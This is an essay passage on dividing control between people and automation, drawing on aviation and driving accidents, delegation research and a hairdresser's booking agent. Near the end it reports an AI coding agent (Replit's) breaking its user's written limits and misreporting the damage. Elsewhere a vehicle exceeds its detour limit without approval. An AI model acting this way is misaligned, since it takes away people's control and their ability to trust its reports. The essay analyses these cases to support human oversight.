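De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that a driver who stays involved still makes mistakes. Sharing control can even encourage new mistakes. In another simulator study, people drove at an average of 113 km/h with steering help and 106 km/h without it.

De Winter's main evidence is a simulated emergency in which the car has to steer round a pedestrian. Suppose the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the simulator results, de Winter calculates how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies:

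| Who steers | Expected collisions |
| --- | --- |
| The automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

The automation does far better because a driver who freezes or turns the wrong way can't cancel its manoeuvre. But the calculation covers only real emergencies. A system with this much authority might also swerve when there is no pedestrian and create an emergency. Its advantage depends on how often that happens, which a simulator can't show.

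Petermeijer concludes that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the surroundings. Trading control makes sense on a motorway, where the automation can usually cope and can give plenty of notice when it can't. In more complicated traffic, where the automation may fail suddenly, the driver should keep her hands on the wheel. Petermeijer illustrates this with hypothetical curves, although a test-track experiment did find that drivers preferred sharing control when the automation steered too close to a parked car.

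They also disagree about emergency braking. Abbink thinks it falls outside the debate, because it acts only when a person would be too slow. De Winter accuses Abbink of excluding the best counterexample. Petermeijer explains more usefully why it works: a car can detect an imminent crash fairly easily, and braking hard is then almost always right. Steering offers more choices, and the wrong one can kill somebody in the next lane.

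### The speed brakes at Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia. The flight was late, so the pilots accepted a more direct approach. This left them too high, so they extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. They also gave the navigation computer a wrong command and flew into the mountains without realising it.

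A letter from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, shows that the speed brakes were already partly extended nearly four minutes before the crash, which killed 159 people (copy held at the University of Bielefeld). They were fully extended by the time the ground warning sounded. The crew began to raise the nose and increase thrust within two seconds of the warning, but nobody retracted the speed brakes. The recording ends 12 seconds after the first warning.

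Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that an automatic mechanism could have saved American Airlines Flight 965. Hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so the computer could safely have retracted the brakes when the pilot demanded full thrust. Colombia's final report, according to the Wikipedia article *American Airlines Flight 965*, estimated more cautiously that if the speed brakes had been retracted one second after the climb began, the aircraft could have passed 150 feet above the point of impact and might then have cleared the trees at the top, but the simulators weren't good enough to settle it.

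Retracting the brakes would have overruled the pilot only in a narrow sense, because he had left them out but wanted to climb. Inagaki suggests that operators could approve such life-saving actions in advance, so that the machine would be using authority they had given it. This seems a good way to let the machine intervene while keeping people in command, at least where the person's aim is as obvious as it was at Cali.

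The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require automatic speed-brake retraction in newly certified airliners and to study it for existing ones (FAA, *NTSB Recommendations, American Airlines Flight 965*, 2022). It also asked for a study of a simpler remedy, a Boeing procedure for guarding the speed-brake handle while the brakes are out (FAA, *Cali Recommendations*, 2022). This procedure would leave the decision with the pilots, but they would have to remember it in an emergency.

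Automatic retraction of speed brakes has its own risk. Some aircraft retract them when the pilot abandons a landing, and others don't. *Go-Around Procedure*, a case study from a company that monitors flight data, warns that pilots who trained on aircraft with automatic retraction may forget to retract the brakes when they switch to aircraft without it.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force went further with the F-16, a fighter that often flies fast and low. Its pilots may black out in tight turns, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning or override a soft limit. In the early version that Inagaki describes, the ground-collision system warns the pilot to pull up. Only if he doesn't respond does the system take over and fly the aircraft away from the ground.

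The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014, and by 2021 it was credited with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness in a turn. His aircraft was diving towards the ground while his instructor shouted at him over the radio, and the system levelled the wings and pulled it up.

The number of saves isn't enough to judge the system, because it leaves out any unwanted manoeuvres. The engineers tried hard to prevent these by putting the need to avoid harming or hindering the pilot ahead of the need to avoid the ground. The system also waits until a pilot would normally have pulled up, and a conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

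### When the sensors are wrong

Qantas flight 72 was cruising over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008 when its nose suddenly dropped. One of three units that supply flight data had sent false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air, so the Airbus A330's computers responded as if the plane might stall, although it was flying normally. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet before he stopped the descent, and it pitched down again less than three minutes later.

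According to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many of them because they hit the ceiling. The computers were supposed to reject false readings from a single unit, but they couldn't handle several brief spikes in a particular pattern. The investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours. That is a very good record, and the same kind of protection has probably prevented some stalls, but on this flight the only danger to the aircraft came from the protection itself.

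Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain repeatedly brought the nose back up, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. A similar fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

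The Lion Air pilots had final authority and could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the previous day and landed safely. But the second crew didn't know which switches to use, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and several other warnings distracted them while they tried to work out what was happening.

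The Ethiopian pilots did know about MCAS and used the switches. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand to bring the nose up. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So an override can fail even when the person understands it, if the machine has already made the situation too difficult to recover from.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to address these faults. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show that the nose is too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

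### Two orders over Überlingen

A pilot may also receive contradictory orders from a person and a machine. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were heading towards each other above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that gives the two crews coordinated advice, one to climb and the other to descend, but can't move the controls itself.

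An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the system on a DHL plane told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know about the automatic advice, and the DHL crew followed their system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

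If the machines had controlled both aircraft, they would probably have separated them. But the pilots could have achieved the same result while keeping their authority, as long as both crews knew which order took priority. The German investigation found that the rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic advice even if a controller contradicts it. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they no longer have to choose between conflicting orders in a few seconds. This works only if nearly all crews comply, because a crew that does the opposite of its advice may fly into the aircraft it is trying to avoid.

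### What the interventions have in common

The successful interventions were mostly brief, and came when the person had no time left or couldn't act.

| Intervention | Was the person out of time? | What triggered it | Could the person stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking | Almost always | An obstacle very close ahead | Often, but with little time to do so |
| F-16 pull-up | Yes, or unconscious | The aircraft's path towards known ground | Yes, with a switch |
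| Qantas flight 72 | No, there was no emergency | False readings from one unit of three | Not at first |
| MCAS | No, there was no emergency | One faulty sensor | Yes, but only if they found the switches early enough |

Lack of time is a good reason to let a machine act, but it isn't enough by itself. MCAS, like the F-16's system, acted on an apparent emergency, but in MCAS's case the emergency wasn't real. So the less time a person has to check the machine, the better its sensors have to be. The take-off example is an exception. Right at V1, continuing is the better choice whether or not the engine has failed, so the machine can act without detecting the failure.

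Reversibility also depends on the time available. A pilot can undo an unwanted nose-down movement at 37,000 feet, but only after it has thrown people against the ceiling. Just after take-off, the same movement may be fatal. Designers can limit the harm by making the machine act once, gently and briefly, and then return control. If the machine keeps repeating an action that the person has opposed, as MCAS did, the person's opposition is a strong sign that something is wrong.

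The ability to override a machine is most valuable when the person can see what the machine is doing and still has time to respond. It does little for an unconscious pilot, and it may harm a driver who panics and cancels a necessary swerve. In these cases, designers need stronger evidence that the machine will be right, since the person can't correct it.

The hairdresser's agent almost never meets these conditions. When she orders it to keep her bookings in a spreadsheet, it has no case for disobeying her, because she has all week to hear its objections and it can't be sure it knows her reasons. But if somebody logs in from an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning and starts copying her customers' records, the agent could lock the account, send her a message and let her unlock it with one tap. If the stranger turns out to be her accountant working late, he loses a few hours until she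 unlocks the account in the morning.

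## How can people delegate without losing command?

An agent that works for a hairdresser will hardly ever have grounds to overrule her, but she can't approve every step it takes. She can instead delegate by telling the agent, before it starts, what to achieve and which limits to keep to. The agent then makes its own choices within those limits and checks with her before making any choice outside them.

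In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller proposes that people direct unmanned military vehicles much as they have long delegated to one another. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match it. She can give detailed or loose instructions. She has to know what the subordinate can and can't do, and they need a shared language for tasks, goals and limits. Each time she delegates, she sets the limits of the subordinate's authority. Wider limits save her more work, and she can change them from task to task.

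This flexibility is the main way delegation differs from the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, each of which sets one relationship between user and agent for a whole job. A hairdresser who delegates can, for example, dictate the cancellation rules word for word and leave the calendar's design entirely to the agent.

### Calling a play

Miller, Raja Parasuraman and others built this idea into a system named Playbook, after a sports team's book of set moves. In American football, a captain who calls a "Hail Mary" wants several players to run far down the field while the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name conveys a goal and a rough method, and the players choose how to run, dodge and block. A captain who wants more control can tell four of them exactly where to run.

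One version of Playbook planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. Its opening screen offered three plays, including "airfield denial", which means stopping the enemy from using an airfield. After picking that play, the user marked a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. She could then press "Finish Plan" and let the planning software do the rest, including choosing the aircraft. A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

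She can also specify much more. The software already divides this kind of mission into flying in, attacking and flying out. She can open the first stage to choose whether the aircraft fly in formation and to limit their altitude on take-off. She can continue down to the individual actions that the aircraft's control software performs, or stop at any level and have the planner fill in the rest. If she picks a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports that it can't make a plan that follows her instructions.

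Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. The right-hand column applies them to the booking page.

| What the supervisor gives | What the subordinate must do | An example from the hairdresser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | "Customers can book without phoning me" |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the result, or report that it can't | "Import my spreadsheet, then build the calendar, then publish" |
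| Things to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | "Don't give customers' phone numbers to another company" |
| Things to include | Include them, or report that it can't | "Ask every new customer about allergies" |
| Priorities | Choose the option that serves them best | "I'd rather turn a customer away than book two at once" |

The early Playbook prototypes let users specify only plans and things to include. Miller and colleagues developed a separate system for priorities, which allocated capacity on a battlefield communications network according to what the commander thought important. The user assigns a value to each kind of outcome, and the software compares the total value of each option.

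Priorities can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but unlike limits, they can be outweighed. Suppose the hairdresser values a double booking at −10 and turning away a customer at −2. A booking system that turns away three customers a month scores −6, which beats one that double-books once a month and scores −10. If the first system turned away six customers a month, it would score −12, and the agent should choose the one that double-books. If the hairdresser wants to rule out double bookings entirely, she has to make that a limit.

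### Capture the flag with eight robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of a simple form of Playbook in a game. Each participant directed up to eight simulated robots trying to capture the flag of an equally large team. Participants could steer the robots manually by marking points for them to travel through, or call plays that the robots carried out by themselves.

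In the first experiment, where participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, the delegation interface helped them succeed more often and finish sooner. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This suggests that people do better when they can move between detailed and loose instructions than when they are limited to one.

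The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed the instructions could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

A computer model of the game suggests why. The researchers assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that a person with eight robots has to step in by hand about twice as often as a person with four. The model's workload estimates were high for people who had to choose both the kind of instruction and the number of robots each time, especially with eight robots. These estimates closely matched the participants' own reports, which makes the explanation plausible, although the model can't confirm the assumptions it was built on.

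Flexibility therefore uses some of the attention that delegation is meant to save. The hairdresser could probably manage one agent this way. If she had eight working on her bookings, accounts and advertising, she might do better with a few fixed arrangements she didn't have to think about.

The game also left out some of the hardest parts of delegation. Everyone knew what winning meant, and the plays existed before the game began. A person who asks an agent for a booking page for her salon may not have worked out what she wants, and the agent has no prewritten play to follow.

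### Orders that leave out the how

Armies have a much older form of delegation, called mission command. The commander states the purpose, the result she wants and how much risk she'll accept, and her subordinates choose how to achieve that result. Australian military doctrine summarizes this as "what not how". The Prussian army developed the idea about 150 years ago, and NATO has since adopted it as its philosophy of command.

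Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend mission command to robots, so that a machine would act by itself within the commander's stated intent. They are responding to demands for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that a person oversees the machine directly and can intervene. Such control requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person takes away much of the machine's speed.

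A fictional evacuation illustrates how a commander can delegate without losing command. A soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to use a driverless ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The first is fast and exposed, the second is partly hidden by trees but often blocked by debris, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above a set level. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, as a human subordinate would.

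On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so the vehicle decides on its own and reports the change. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%, so it messages the commander, but the message is delayed. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when it couldn't get an answer. With a badly wounded soldier on board, going on was probably right. But the vehicle had exceeded its limit, and the commander's approval came too late to decide whether it should. If the commander had set the limit because friendly artillery was about to fire on the other trails, the same choice could have killed the soldier. The order covered a long detour but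 not a failed message, so when the message failed, the vehicle determined how firm the limit was.

The person giving an order should therefore specify what to do if nobody answers. The hairdresser's choice is easy because she loses little if her agent stops and waits until the evening. The commander would have to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of an unchecked detour, preferably before the vehicle left.

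Some parts of mission command don't carry over to machines. Robert Bunker assessed its principles in 2020 and concluded that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic about most of the other principles, such as acting on the commander's intent, but agree with him about trust. Soldiers and their commanders build trust in each other through shared experience and common beliefs. A commander can become confident that a vehicle will do its job, but the vehicle doesn't trust her in return.

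That matters because human units rely partly on trust. A lieutenant who trusts her commander can admit a mistake early or question an order that seems wrong, since she expects a fair hearing. A machine may also report its mistakes, but only if its designers made it do so. Confidence in a machine also has to come mainly from tests. In the story, the army trained and certified the vehicle for such missions months in advance. Nobody has certified the agent to run a salon's diary, so the hairdresser has to give it narrow authority at first and widen that authority as she sees how it behaves.

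### The rules nobody writes down

Even careful delegation leaves most of what a person wants unsaid. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that a football captain doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, though shooting them might well help the play succeed. The players share a background of rules and priorities, which Miller calls a "backplane". This shared background also helps them when a plan fails. A quarterback who can't find anyone to throw to may run with the ball, because he knows without being told that the team wants to gain ground.

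Miller observes that if a supervisor had to write all of this down, her instructions would become a computer program. Some machines already have a small backplane, such as a drone that may fly back to a set point when it loses its signal. Miller suggests that a machine should also give a warning before it starts a play that would leave it low on fuel, much as a soldier might tell an officer that he can carry out an order but may not come back, and ask whether the officer is sure.

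Today's language models have far more of this background knowledge than the machines of 2014 did. The hairdresser probably doesn't need to tell her agent not to publish her customers' phone numbers. But an agent can have most of this common knowledge and still lack information about her own routine, such as how she fits in a quick cut while another customer's dye takes. She may not think to mention this because it's so ordinary to her.

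The vehicle repeats its orders, which suggests a partial remedy. Before it writes any code, the agent could describe the page it intends to build, including whatever it has assumed where she gave no instruction. If the description includes "each appointment takes up all of your time from start to finish", she'll see the mistake. She wouldn't see it if the agent repeated only what she had asked for.

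### What each side has to see

In the approaches discussed so far, the person gives instructions mainly at the start and the machine reports mainly at the end. Johnson and colleagues pay more attention to the work in between. Their approach, coactive design, centres on interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other while they work.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues name three abilities that the person and the machine both need. Each must be able to observe the other's state and what it knows about the task, predict the other well enough to plan around it, and direct the other by giving an order, asking for help or passing on a warning.

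They turn this into a method called interdependence analysis. The designer divides the job into small pieces and lists the abilities each one requires. For each ability, she asks whether the machine can do the work alone, whether it can do so reliably, and whether a person could help. She then asks the same questions with the roles reversed. Wherever one party could help the other, the design must let them see, predict or direct whatever the help depends on.

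A simplified analysis of the booking page might look like this:

| Piece of the job | Can the agent do it alone? | How could the hairdresser help? | What the design needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the code that saves a booking | Yes | She can't | Nothing from her |
| Set the rules for appointments | Yes, but it may get them wrong | She knows how her day runs | A sample Saturday that she can fill in and correct |
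| Keep within the budget | Only if it knows how many bookings to expect | She knows how busy spring gets | A question about numbers, and a forecast of the bill |
| Notice that customers are giving up | Partly, since it sees errors but not annoyance | They complain to her in the salon | A quick way for her to report trouble and pause the page |

Someone choosing a level of automation would assign each row a number. The appointment rules might get level 5, at which the agent proposes rules and the hairdresser approves them. That would settle who has the right to decide, but it wouldn't show that the hairdresser can judge the rules only when they are applied to a sample Saturday, not when they are written as code. The analysis produces a list of things to build, which is more useful to a designer than a number.

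It also covers how the user and the agent help each other. The agent needs to predict when the hairdresser can answer, so that it saves its questions for after closing time. If it needs last spring's figures, it should be able to ask her for them and work on something else until she finds them.

In 2013, a team from Johnson's institute that used coactive design won DARPA's virtual robotics contest, in which people directed a simulated robot over a poor communications link. The win shows that the method can work in a demanding setting. But the team also had excellent engineers, and we can't tell from one win how much the method contributed.

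### What it means to defer to people

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) turn this kind of research into 14 rules of thumb for designers. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after trials with two groups of practitioners, eight in the first and 13 in the second.

One rule is "defer to people". Because users are responsible for what the system produces, it must follow their directions and let them take full control. This is close to Billings's argument about pilots. But Jalaeian and colleagues argue that an override isn't enough, because a machine can also control people by influencing what they think. They want designers to help people break away from the machine's assessment when it's wrong.

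Displays can be ranked by how assertive they are. The least assertive only show information. Above them are displays that highlight, recommend, interrupt, block the user's work or take over. Recommending is already moderately assertive, and so is filtering out information the machine classifies as irrelevant. The pilots who accepted a bad route between two storms were free to refuse it, but the computer had influenced them before they compared routes. An agent that fully defers to the hairdresser would sometimes ask what she wants before it recommends anything.

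Another rule is that people should be able to become more or less involved as the work requires. They should be able to do the task, if necessary, without relying fully on the machine, and they should have enough time to step in. This is a demanding standard. The hairdresser can't write the code for a booking page, however much time she has, but she can take over the bookings if she has a recent copy of them and a telephone. When someone delegates work she can't do, full control may have to mean control of the service the work provides.

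Jalaeian and colleagues say that their rules still need testing in practice. The rule "defer to people" also needs exceptions, since a fighter jet that deferred to its unconscious pilot would fly into the ground. But it seems a sound default for an agent that can wait all evening for an answer.

### Plan first, then act

Most experiments on delegation used robots or aircraft, but *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested it with an AI agent that did everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. In a simulation, 248 people used the agent, which wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers examined what happened when users got involved at each stage.

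According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, the quality of the plan and the user's involvement in execution affected how well person and agent performed together, how much people trusted the agent, and whether that trust was justified. He and colleagues concluded that such agents can work well when the plan is good and the user is involved as needed in carrying it out. They also found that people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

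This complicates the advice to keep the planning and delegate the execution, because involvement in execution was one of the things that helped. One possible reason is that execution fills in details that a plan leaves out. "Book the cheapest direct flight" looks fine in a plan, and the user may not notice that the agent has picked the wrong Friday until it enters the date.

The result suggests that approving a plan at the start isn't enough, and that the hairdresser should see the work again at points where she can judge it, such as a page with made-up bookings. It doesn't mean that people should supervise every command. Anyone can check a date or a price, but the hairdresser would learn nothing from watching an agent install a database. The study's tasks were short, so they don't show how well a plan holds up over several months.

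### What the hairdresser might write

A delegation for the booking page can combine these ideas in five parts: the purpose and her priorities, what is fixed, what the agent may choose, what it must bring back to her, and how she can undo the result.

| Part | What she writes |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | "Customers should be able to book, move and cancel appointments without phoning me. The page should fit the way I work, so I can cut one person's hair while another's dye takes. If you have to choose, I'd rather lose a booking than promise two people the same minutes." |
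| Fixed limits | "Spend no more than $20 a month, even in my busiest month. Use invented customers until I say the page is ready. Never contact a real customer." |
| Your choice | "The programming language, the database, the libraries, the files and the order of the work, as long as you keep to the limits." |
| Bring back to me | "Any company that would receive customers' details, anything you want to delete or merge, anything that would take more than an hour to undo, and any rule about who can book what and when. Ask after six, and tell me what each option would change for me or my customers. If I don't answer, leave that part and do something else." |
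| Undoing it | "Save the bookings every night in a file that opens in my spreadsheet. Keep a list of my standing rules where I can read and change them. Before we open, switch the page off and show me that I can run a day from the file." |

She could write this in about 20 minutes without knowing anything about databases. The agent makes nearly all of the technical choices, but under conditions that would have prevented several of the earlier accidents. The budget covers the busiest month, so a database that's free only in winter doesn't qualify. The agent has to show her which customers' records it plans to merge. When she decides to open on Mondays, she can find her old rule about Mondays on the list and delete it.

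The third part, which states the choices that belong to the agent, tells it what not to ask. If she listed only limits, a cautious agent might still ask her about every library. Miller describes delegation as a kind of contract, in which the supervisor won't blame a subordinate who stays within the space she has given him. An agent doesn't fear blame, but the contract still helps the person, because if something goes wrong, she can see whether the agent broke a limit or she set the wrong one.

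Delegation also makes it easier to decide what to report. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues at once. She wants to see the plans first, then hear brief updates, and be interrupted only when something departs significantly from the plan. Without an agreed plan, nobody could tell which events justified interrupting her.

The hairdresser will still forget things. In this example, she mentions hair dye in the first part only because she has already had trouble with it. On her first attempt she would probably have left it out and depended on the agent to recognise that the length of an appointment is a "rule about who can book what and when". So the delegation needs the sample bookings and a way to undo changes as well as the limits.

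### When the agent doesn't keep to its limits

A limit in a written instruction works only if the agent follows it. In 2014, Miller thought machines were better than people in this respect. A person may pretend to follow orders while pursuing her own aims, but machines, "to date at least", had never tried to mislead a supervisor like this. That assumption looks less safe now that Replit's agent has broken its user's written limits and given him a false account of the damage, though this may not count as trying to mislead him.

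One way to keep command is to have something other than the agent enforce the limits. Miller notes that oil refineries and nuclear power plants carry out complicated commands within fail-safe behaviours that engineers have built into the plant and its control system. Similarly, the hairdresser can give the agent a payment card that declines anything over $20 a month, and keep the real customer list and her email password to herself until she has tried the page. A capable agent might find a way round some of these limits, but they will stop an agent that has merely forgotten an instruction.

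The nightly file should also be stored where the agent can't change it. If the agent can delete both the bookings and the only copy, she may be left with no way to restore them. She should open the file herself now and then, since the agent may be wrong when it reports that the backup succeeded.

Barriers work for money, passwords and files because a bank or a computer can recognise a forbidden action. They can't enforce the hairdresser's instruction to check with her about any rule on who can book what and when. If the agent makes such a rule without noticing, no barrier stops it and she gets no message. Her best chance of finding out is to fill a made-up Saturday with test bookings before she opens the page to clients, and again after every large change.
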